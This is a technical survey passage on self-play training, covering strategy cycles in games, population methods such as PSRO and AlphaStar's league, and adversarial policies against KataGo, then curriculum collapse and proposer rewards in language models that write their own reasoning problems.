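In self-play, whether a move is good depends on an opponent that changes with every update, whereas a correct answer to a fixed problem stays correct however the model changes. A self-play policy can therefore beat every opponent it trains against and end up no stronger than when it started, even with an exact reward.

### Progress that goes in a circle

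In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the current policy always plays rock, the best response is paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. Each new policy will always beat the previous one but lose to the one before that. They all average zero against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. After a thousand rounds of this, the policy would be no better, even though each new version had a perfect win rate against the previous one.

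Neural networks change more gradually. A policy playing its current self has a 50% win rate, counting draws as half a win, which is even less informative because it is the same whether the policy is improving, staying the same or cycling through the same strategies.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, responds to the average of all earlier policies instead of the latest one. Suppose it starts with rock and switches whenever a new move does at least as well as the current one. It then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and so on. After ten policies, the average is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. After 100, it is 34%, 33% and 33%. The best counter-strategy gains 0.1 points per game against the first average and 0.01 against the second.

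Only the average of the policies approaches playing each move one third of the time. The latest policy still plays a single move every time, so anyone who knows that move can beat it. To benefit from fictitious play, researchers have to keep the old policies and pick one at random for each game, or train a network to imitate their average.

### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game by a function φ(v, w). It is positive if agent v tends to beat agent w, and it changes sign when the two swap places. One choice is v's probability of winning minus one half. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

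$$\varphi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

It is cyclic if every agent's results average out to zero over all opponents:

$$\int \varphi(v,w)\,dw = 0 \quad \text{for every } v$$

Every game of this kind is provably the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) computes the transitive part from each agent's rating, which is its average result against the whole population. The cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain.

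Suppose A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. The values of φ for these matchups are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each agent's rating is its average φ against all three agents, counting 0 for a match against itself, so A is rated 0.067 and B and C are each rated −0.033. By these ratings, A should beat each of the others 60% of the time, and B and C should be even. The cyclic part adds 20 percentage points for A against B, B against C, and C against A, so A loses to C in most games despite having the highest rating.

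The ratings also depend on which players are in the population. Adding a second copy of C would give A and B equal ratings, even though no player's strategy had changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a policy that beats the latest version of itself also beats all the earlier ones. Where this assumption holds, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent. In the Elo rating system used in chess, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. At a 99% win rate, the curve is only 4% as steep as at 50%, so the policy learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the policy, so the policy continues to win some games and lose others.

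### Where the cycles are

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are most common at middling skill. In its picture of a game as a spinning top, height is skill, and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles at that level. The shape is narrow at the upper end because few strategies play almost perfectly, and at the lower end because few lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle because many styles of play are each good against some and bad against others.

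The proof that very long cycles exist uses strange strategies. In Go, two players can begin by placing stones on their own halves of the board to encode identity numbers. Both then look up the pair of numbers in a shared table that specifies the winner, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle. Each player can send at least 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't establish that cycles become rare among strong players.

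The evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from simulations. For each game, the researchers used standard search methods to build about 1,000 agents of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. In the real games they examined, cycles were widest among agents of middling strength. Colonel Blotto, a resource-division game that theorists often study, didn't have this shape.

They also simulated training with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, while those above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every real game. Training that starts from human games or uses search begins at a higher level of skill, where there should be fewer styles to cover. But a sample of strategies built with standard search methods could easily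 miss an odd one that beats strong players.

### Training against a population

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general algorithm for training against populations, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start with a single policy, such as random play.
2. Play all the policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
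3. Use the table to compute a mixture, which gives the probability of facing each policy.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

Several older methods differ only in the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the circular rock-paper-scissors procedure, and weighting all earlier policies equally gives fictitious play. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a mixture that no policy in the population can beat on average. Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper and then scissors, and then finds the mixture of one third each.

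An equilibrium can give some policies no weight, so a new policy may get no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore keep every policy's probability above a minimum. Populations also take a lot of compute. For two players, a population of 100 policies needs a table with 10,000 entries, and each new policy needs its own training run.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared these methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divided ten coins among three areas. The final self-play agent did worst. Fictitious play and double oracle performed about equally, and the researchers' own method, which trains each useful agent against the opponents it already beats or ties, did best. But when they kept every agent that self-play had produced instead of only the last, the collection slightly outperformed fictitious play and double oracle, so much of self-play's weakness in Blotto came from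 discarding old agents. In a second game, the collection still came last, though by a smaller margin than the final agent alone.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate population called a league (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The league contained the agents in training and frozen copies of their earlier versions.

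The main agents tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against old opponents they could no longer beat and past exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses. For past players, the league chose opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)\big)^{p}$$

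where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. If p is 2 and an agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. Fictitious play would choose each of them a third of the time and spend many games on opponents the agent almost always beats.

Main exploiters trained only against the main agents and their earlier versions. Once an exploiter beat all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human players. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to practice partners who try to expose a friend's flaws rather than beat every opponent.

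The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. Its final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map and one match-up to find out which parts of the league mattered. The last column of the table gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
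|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play and the mixture had nearly the same rating, but pure self-play typically lost more games than it won against at least one of its own past versions. Fictitious play prevented most of this forgetting but learned far more slowly. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. On the standard Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the agent trained without exploiters. The same two additions raised a score for how well the whole league resists exploitation from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

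Human data also contributed variety. An agent trained without it reached a rating of only 149. The others started by imitating human games, received a penalty for departing too far from them, and sometimes got extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human player. AlphaStar played its matches against people under anonymous accounts, so they didn't test whether someone could find a weakness by playing it repeatedly.

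### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained mainly by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs can beat the attacker but lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle.

In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late and loses it. The attack can succeed even when KataGo uses ten million search steps (visits) per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

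KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data, including positions from two newer attackers in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained an older attacker further against the improved program. The attacker learned to produce a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which used 65,536 visits per move. The attack had been more successful against the undefended program, so the added positions helped but didn't remove the weakness. The study also tested two other defences, repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different type of network, but newly trained attackers beat those versions too.

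Self-play corrects a mistake only if the mistake affects the result of a game the program plays. If neither copy of KataGo builds such rings and attacks them, misjudging a ring doesn't affect the result. Both copies have the same blind spot, so the win rate between them stays at 50%, and more games of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Extra search makes the attack harder but doesn't reliably stop it, probably because the search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to estimate who is ahead.

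The result also qualifies the spinning-top picture. Cycles may well disappear among nearly perfect players, but a program can be far stronger than any human without being close to perfect. Adding exploiters like AlphaStar's to training would be a natural remedy, since they are trained to find such weaknesses. A few exploiters might not be enough, though, because training the Go program against one version of the ring left it open to another.

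### Language models that play games

Researchers have used games with language models mainly to improve general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. One network played both sides, and the rules determined the reward. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. When the same base model was instead given supervised training on 25,000 games played by a larger model, its score rose to 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only two points from self-play, about one more than from supervised training.

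The study compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that made random moves collapsed. Training against the language models Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off and were smaller on benchmarks than those from self-play.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also cite win rates as evidence that the model was exploiting its fixed opponent, Gemini. The model won 0% of games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50.9% and 52.3%. These figures are inconclusive, because a model that was getting better at the games would also win more often against Gemini. A steady win rate of about 51% against a recent version is as compatible with cycling through strategies as with continued improvement. The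 benchmark scores are better evidence for self-play.

A win rate against one opponent can hide large differences between models. In another comparison, the researchers trained a separate model on each of the three games and tested all three on Pig Dice, which the models hadn't practised. Each won at least 97.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. When they played one another, the poker model won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation model won 1.1%.

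Self-play can also damage a language model's reasoning even when the game engine scores every result correctly. With plain REINFORCE, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving little more than a move in each answer. Its average on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. SPIRAL avoids this by subtracting a running average of the reward for each game and player position. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The average reward is +0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, so after the subtraction a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player 1.4. Without the correction, training penalizes the second player's text more often than it rewards it, even if the reasoning is sound. This effect of position would cancel out over a very large batch, but it adds noise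 in an ordinary one. With the correction, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the benchmark average rose from 40% to 47%.

A successor, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), varies the games instead of the opponents. A language model wrote 26 new two-player games. The code that assigns rewards was fixed, and a second model had to program each game independently from its written rules. If the two versions ever gave different results, the researchers rejected the game. Changing the rules, board sizes and notation produced 336 variants, including versions of the three original games.

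Qwen3-4B-Base was first trained on games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Training on the same amount of text from SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6%, so the wider choice of games added about two points. Reasoning data without games gave 60.8%. Self-play against a copy of the current model then raised the average from 62.5% to 64.9%, so about seven eighths of the total gain came from imitating a stronger model.

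Training against the current self works better than training against a fixed opponent in these results, but the main comparisons in both studies don't include a population of past versions or exploiters. AlphaStar's experiments suggest that mixing in past versions would reduce forgetting with little loss of strength. Forgetting matters less if the games are only practice for other kinds of reasoning, since a model can forget how to beat an old opponent at tic-tac-toe without getting worse at mathematics. If a model has to withstand real opponents, the KataGo attacks are a good reason to train new attackers against it, even if it does well against itself.

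## How a model that writes its own problems comes to repeat itself

A model that writes its own problems has far more freedom than a self-play model limited by the rules of a game, but it can still end up writing nearly the same problem over and over. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gives examples from a mathematics model. One problem is to find the smallest n that makes xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 divisible by x² + x + 1. Two others use x⁴ + 1 and x³ + x² + x + 1 as the divisor. The answers are 2, 7 and 3, but the same argument gives all of them.

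### One round of Absolute Zero and one of R-Zero

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, trains a single language model to both propose and solve problems about short Python programs. The solver has to predict what a program returns, find an input that makes it return a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

For a prediction problem, the proposer sees a few earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input. Python runs the program, which weeds out broken ones and supplies the correct answer. The solver then attempts the problem several times. If its solve rate is p, the proposer's reward is

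$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the problem earns 0.875 if one attempt is correct and 0.5 if four are. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, and the update trains the model in both roles.

*R-Zero* (2025), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, starts with two copies of a base model and trains them in turn, on mathematics problems in ordinary language. While the solver stays frozen, the proposer writes problems and the solver answers each one several times. No program supplies the right answer, so the solver's most common answer takes its place, even though it may be wrong. The share s of attempts that give this answer stands in for the solve rate, and the proposer earns

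$$1 - 2\,\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when all of them do. The proposer then freezes and writes a large set of problems. The solver trains on those of middling difficulty and earns a reward whenever it matches the majority answer.

R-Zero also penalizes repetition within a batch. It groups problems with similar wording, using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Each problem then loses reward in proportion to the size of its group. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, write the full reward as

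$$R = \min(s,\,1-s) - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{|B|}$$

where C is the problem's group, B is the batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is half the reward given above, so it peaks at 0.5.

### Why one kind of problem takes over

Neither difficulty reward depends on what a problem is about. Once a proposer finds one template with the right solve rate, it gets no extra reward for finding another. The reward for that template falls as the solver gets better at it, but the proposer can often restore the difficulty with larger numbers or an extra condition.

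Training also favours whichever template is already common, just as it favours the more common of two correct answers. If 30% of a proposer's problems follow one algebra template and 10% follow one geometry template, and only these earn a reward, the earlier calculation applies and the geometry share falls to about 4%.

R-Zero's repetition penalty only weakly discourages copying. In a batch of 100 problems that includes ten near-copies, with λ set to 1, each copy loses 0.10. A copy on which half the solver's attempts agree still gets a reward of 0.40. A problem unlike any other in the batch loses only 0.01, but if 80% of the solver's attempts agree on its answer, its reward is just 0.19, so the proposer gets more reward by copying. If the whole batch falls into one group, every problem receives the same penalty, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the average reward. The penalty also ignores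 earlier batches, so the proposer can return to an old template without any extra penalty.

Changing the target difficulty doesn't seem to help. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave Absolute Zero a reward that, like R-Zero's, peaks at a solve rate of one half. Entropy fell much as before, and final validation accuracy was 2% lower.

### Two problems that need the same steps

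Whether a set of problems looks varied depends on the measure. Li and colleagues compare an old puzzle with one about vehicles. The old puzzle asks how many rabbits a farmer has if his chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in all. The other asks how many cars are in a car park if its 50 vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, have 164 wheels in all.

In both cases the solver has to find y from

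$$x + y = n_1, \qquad 2x + 4y = n_2$$

so y is (n₂ − 2n₁)/2. There are 12 rabbits and 32 cars. The two texts have no two-word sequence in common, so their BLEU score is zero without smoothing, and R-Zero's penalty treats them as completely different.

Many other measures use embeddings, which are vectors a neural network computes to represent what a text means. Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. An embedding of these problems may reflect their shared algebra, their different stories, or both.

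| Measure | What it compares | Result for the two puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU and Self-BLEU | Shared word sequences | Completely different |
| Novelty rate and Vendi score | Embeddings of the problem texts | Depends on the embedding model |
| Cluster coverage | The region of embedding space each text falls in | The same only if both fall in one region |
| Code similarity | Embeddings of programs that solve the problems | Nearly identical |
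| Language-model judge | Method and structure | Duplicates, if its instructions say to ignore the story |

Self-BLEU is the average overlap in wording between each problem and the rest of the set. The novelty rate is the share of new problems whose embeddings are far from those of every earlier problem. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct types a set contains. Put the similarities between all n problems in a matrix, divide it by n, and take its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. The score is

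$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

A set of identical problems scores 1, and a set of n unrelated problems scores n. Two problems with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 types.

### How soon the problems stop changing

Chae and colleagues trained Absolute Zero with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Entropy fell in both roles, though the proposer's stayed higher than the solver's. In the 3-billion-parameter model, overall entropy fell more slowly when they left the proposer untrained. They suggest that training both roles puts twice as much pressure on the shared weights. But templated problems are no easier to detect from entropy than templated reasoning.

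In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero's loop for five rounds instead of the original three, and required the solver to match the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority answer. Almost all the change in the proposer came between the first and second rounds. The solver's average accuracy on new problems, judged by agreement among its answers, rose from 50% to 86% with 4-billion-parameter models and from 71% to 92% with 8-billion-parameter ones, leaving most problems too easy to use.

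The proposer's entropy and the Vendi score also stopped changing after the second round, as did epiplexity, which estimates how much structure a model can learn from the problems. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout, so someone monitoring only those two would have had no warning.

This differs from a proposer that keeps earning rewards by reusing a template, since a problem on which 92% of attempts agree earns no reward in this set-up. The proposer may have stopped adapting because it received too little reward. In the last round, only 6.4% of the larger model's problems fell in the range that earns a reward, and the proposer learned from problems in groups of four. If the problems were independent, about 77% of groups would contain no rewarded problem, and only the repetition penalty would distinguish the problems within those groups.

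Li and colleagues found more direct signs of repetition in R-Zero. The wording penalty fell over time, but the problems required increasingly similar steps to solve, both within a round and across rounds. They call this the "diversity illusion". To check it, they gave GPT-4o each new problem with its three closest predecessors, and it labeled 71% of the new problems as duplicates at first and 84% later.

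Those percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to lean towards "duplicate" and to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates. The rise is also hard to interpret, because the pool of earlier problems grows every round, so even a proposer that never changed would match more of them over time. With the remedy Li and colleagues propose, though, the duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53% as the pool grew.

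Mishra compared problems written by R-Zero's trained proposer with those written by an untrained model, sorting both into 128 clusters derived from competition problems. The untrained model's problems fell in 89 clusters, and R-Zero's fell in 65. The ten fullest clusters held 61.2% of the untrained model's problems and 79.5% of R-Zero's. One cluster, made up almost entirely of polynomial-divisibility problems like those above, held 951 of R-Zero's problems, roughly two fifths of its total. Measured by entropy, the untrained model's problems were as spread out as if they had filled 31 clusters equally, and R-Zero's as if they had filled 13. Mishra calls this narrowing "curriculum collapse".

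### What the remedies act on

Besides R-Zero's wording penalty, researchers have tried rewarding distance from earlier problems, comparing solution methods, restricting the proposer's vocabulary and rewarding coverage of different subjects. The table gives accuracy in mathematics with and without each change. The models and benchmarks differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

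| Method | What it acts on | Uses earlier rounds? | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSIR's diversity reward | Distance between problem texts | Yes | 26.8% | 29.6% |
| R-Diverse | Similarity of solution programs | Yes | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 8 billion parameters | Tokens the proposer can use | No | 39.4% | 43.8% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 4 billion parameters | Tokens the proposer can use | No | 38.3% | 36.5% |
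| Prism | Coverage of 128 clusters | Yes | 79.6% | 81.0% |

Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, train one model to both propose and solve problems, starting from a single problem, "What is 1+1?". A diversity reward gives the proposer more for a problem whose embedding is farther from that of the nearest earlier problem. The proposer is also rewarded for suitable difficulty and longer solutions. Removing the diversity reward when training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct cut the number of concepts covered from 5,914 to 3,328 and mathematics accuracy from 29.57% to 26.84%. The model scored 25.58% before self-play, so about two thirds of the gain disappeared. Accuracy on general reasoning also fell, from 17.02% to 14.52%.

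Two problems that require the same skill can still have different text embeddings if their stories differ. R-Diverse tries to avoid this by comparing solution methods. A coding model first translates each problem into a short Python function, replacing names such as "rabbits" with neutral variables and moving the numbers into the function's inputs. The hens problem and the cars problem should then have the same function body. A second model turns the code into an embedding, which R-Diverse uses to measure similarity. This works only for problems whose solution can be written as a program, and the coding model can translate a problem incorrectly.

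R-Diverse also keeps a memory of usable problems from all earlier rounds. The extra penalty is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{max} - 0.5]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{mean} - 0.25]_+$$

where max and mean are the new problem's highest and average similarity to the memory, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. A problem with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the largest possible difficulty reward. The first term discourages copies of a single old problem, and the second discourages problems from a crowded area. The memory also supplies 30% of the solver's training problems, to reduce forgetting.

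On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6%. With R-Diverse, the average rose every round and reached 52.6%. R-Diverse also kept the problems about equally hard for the solver that the proposer trained against, which got between 47% and 51% of each round's new problems right, as measured against GPT-4o's answers.

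Removing the memory penalty and replay together lowered the final average to 49.6%, and going back to comparing wording lowered it to 50.5%. Differences of two or three points are hard to interpret here. Between the second and fourth rounds, the score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 rose from 2.2% to 16.0%, which alone added two points to the seven-benchmark average.

Vocabulary dropout blocks a random part of the vocabulary for each batch, usually 15% or 25%, without changing the reward or blocking the tokens needed for formatting. With 25% blocked, a phrase that needs ten particular tokens is available in only 5.6% of batches, so the proposer can't rely on fixed wording. It can still express the same template in other words, so the effect on the problems themselves is less certain than the effect on their wording.

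The best mask strength depends on the model. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average by 4.4 points, but AMC and AIME 2025 account for about 70% of that gain, and the baseline's AMC score had a standard error of 7.7 points. Blocking 25% lowered the smaller solver's average by 1.8 points, while blocking 15% raised it by a point. When a large proposer wrote problems for a small solver, the mask lowered the average by 1.4 points. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two entropy remedies from ordinary RLVR, raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average by about two points but left the problems' length and vocabulary almost unchanged.

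The mask also introduces a deliberate mismatch between sampling and training, because the trainer computes probabilities over the full vocabulary. If the mask blocks a single token that had a 90% probability, every other token becomes ten times as likely in the sampler as in the trainer. Five rounds are too few to show whether the mismatch causes problems in long runs.

Prism, Mishra's method, rewards the proposer for writing problems in neglected clusters. If g is the reward for suitable difficulty, n_c is a running count of visits to the problem's cluster and n̄ is the average count, the full reward is

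$$r = g\,\big(1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\big)$$

The reward is six times g for a problem in an unvisited cluster, 2.8 times g in a cluster with the average count, and hardly more than g in a cluster with five times the average. Because g multiplies the whole expression and is zero for a problem of the wrong difficulty, such a problem gets no reward, however rare it is. The clusters come from a fixed set of about 12,500 human-written problems, so the method can't reward a subject missing from that set. Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer.

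With Prism, the problems covered 107 clusters, and accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.4 points, or about seven problems. Accuracy was lower than with R-Zero at two of the four bonus strengths Mishra tested. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new implementation, but its results on five benchmarks match those reported by Li and colleagues to two decimal places. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

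### Does more variety improve the solver?

Prism's coverage result comes from the same embeddings and clusters that its reward uses, so an improvement on that measure is expected. Most of R-Diverse's diversity results have the same problem. Vocabulary dropout provides more independent evidence because it doesn't optimize any measure of diversity. It halved Self-BLEU, added about 15 types to the Vendi score and raised epiplexity by about 35%.

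Dineen and colleagues also tested whether the problems themselves were better for training. They took the final problem sets from four 8-billion-parameter runs, kept only the problems whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. Average accuracy was 41.3% with problems from the vocabulary-dropout run, compared with 38.2% for ordinary R-Zero, 39.4% for KL-Cov and 37.5% for Clip-Cov. Since GPT-5-mini had confirmed the answers in every set, more accurate answers probably don't explain the difference. The number of problems is harder to rule out, because in a separate check vocabulary dropout produced about twice as many correctly answered problems of suitable difficulty as R-Zero.

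A proposer can write varied problems that teach the solver nothing, so variety isn't enough. The proposer needs training to keep its problems at the right difficulty, even though that training can also make them repetitive. Freezing the proposer slowed the loss of entropy in Absolute Zero, but in OpenSIR it cut mathematics accuracy from 29.57% to 25.89%, barely above the untrained model. The frozen proposer couldn't adjust to the solver's progress, and the average solve rate fell from 72% to 65% while its standard deviation rose from 4.5 to 17.4 points.

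### When problems written during training are more varied

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, by contrast, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) report that problems the proposer wrote during training stayed more diverse than a set written in advance.

This may be because a fixed set can be repetitive too. In Mishra's data, more than 60% of the untrained model's problems fell into ten clusters. A proposer in training changes with each update, so its problems come from several different distributions. Suppose an untrained model uses 20 templates for the fixed set, while a proposer in training uses only ten per round, but a new ten each time. After four rounds, the proposer has used 40 templates, twice as many as the fixed set.

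Which set looks more varied could then depend on how long training runs. Early rounds may add new kinds of problems to the pool, while later rounds mostly repeat old ones. When Dineen and colleagues pooled the problems from all rounds of ordinary R-Zero, the Vendi score rose at first and levelled off after the second or third round. Researchers who stopped there could reasonably conclude that training had increased diversity. The solver's accuracy can also still look good at that point, as R-Zero's did in the third round before it fell.

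Run length can't be the whole explanation, however. The proposer in Dineen and colleagues' study had already stopped adapting by the second round. OpenSIR's problems became more varied over 200 training steps, expanding from mostly arithmetic, algebra and geometry to include calculus, statistics and other subjects. A longer run therefore needn't be more repetitive if the reward favours new problems. The number of rounds is also a poor guide to the amount of training. In R-Diverse, five rounds contain only 25 proposer updates.

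Chae and colleagues suggest that a changing set of problems may help a model keep its range. Their Absolute Zero models beat the base models with few attempts per problem and did worse with many, but the loss wasn't statistically significant. They take this as a sign that self-play preserves range better than ordinary RLVR does. The result doesn't prove that, and a direct comparison would need to train the same base model with each method for the same number of updates.

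A similar comparison could test how run length affects problem diversity. Researchers could measure the diversity of each round's problems, then pool all the rounds so far and compare a sample from the pool with an equal-sized set written in advance. If the individual rounds became narrower while the pooled sample stayed more varied than the fixed set, both findings would be correct.

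## Problems that earn reward without teaching the solver

Suppose a proposer asks whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is odd. A program can compute the answer, but a language model can't work it out, so it guesses and is right about half the time. A reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half gives the proposer the highest score for this question. But the solver can learn at most one fact from it, and the proposer can then ask about the next digit.

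A training problem's value depends on what the solver can do after training on it, but the solve rate measures only how hard the problem is for the current solver. More varied problems wouldn't fix this, because the proposer could add variety by asking about the digits of e, √2 or any other constant.

### Earlier ways to reward useful tasks

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, made the proposer carry out each task before setting it. One agent, Alice, acts in a simulated world for a while and then stops. A second agent, Bob, has to undo what she did or repeat it from the same starting point. Their rewards are

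$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma\,\max(0,\ t_B - t_A)$$

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps they take and γ sets the scale. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 20, she earns 15γ. She does best with short tasks that Bob finds slow or can't finish.

These tasks helped only when they resembled the target task. In one maze, the target task began in the dark, and the agent had to turn on a light before it could do anything else. The researchers tested two versions of the practice game, with the same reward formulas and the light starting on 70% of the time. In the version where Bob undoes Alice's actions, he often had to turn the light back on, and practice sped up learning of the target task. In the version where he repeats her actions, he seldom practised turning it on, and the method did poorly.

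PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains two solvers and rewards the proposer for the gap between their scores, called regret. An impossible task earns nothing because both solvers fail, and the question about π earns nothing on average because both guess equally well. But a task on which one solver happens to be stronger earns a reward whether or not learning it helps with anything else.

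Learning-progress rewards measure the improvement directly, by comparing performance before and after practice. The result depends on which questions the trainer uses for the comparison. A solver that has memorized the trillionth digit improves from 50% to 100% on that question but does not improve on other digits. The measurement is also noisy. With 64 attempts before practice and 64 after, the difference between two solve rates near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a real gain of five points would be hard to detect.

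### A judge of relevance and clarity

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a third role, the Guide, which judges whether a new problem is likely to help the solver learn. They used Lean 4, a language for formal proofs that a compiler can check. The solver can't earn a reward by guessing, because it has to supply a complete proof. But the compiler only checks whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving.

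Bailey and colleagues aimed to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed target set. To build the set, they started from a large collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. Translated statements are sometimes false, so they dropped any whose negation an existing prover could prove. They also dropped statements that provers solved easily. They then drew 5,000 of the rest at random and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323.

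The solver, proposer and Guide all started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target that is still unsolved, the proposer reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help to prove it. The solver makes eight attempts at the new theorem too. The proposer's reward is the product of two scores:

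$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The first is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, but it drops to zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The second comes from the Guide's ratings:

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero.

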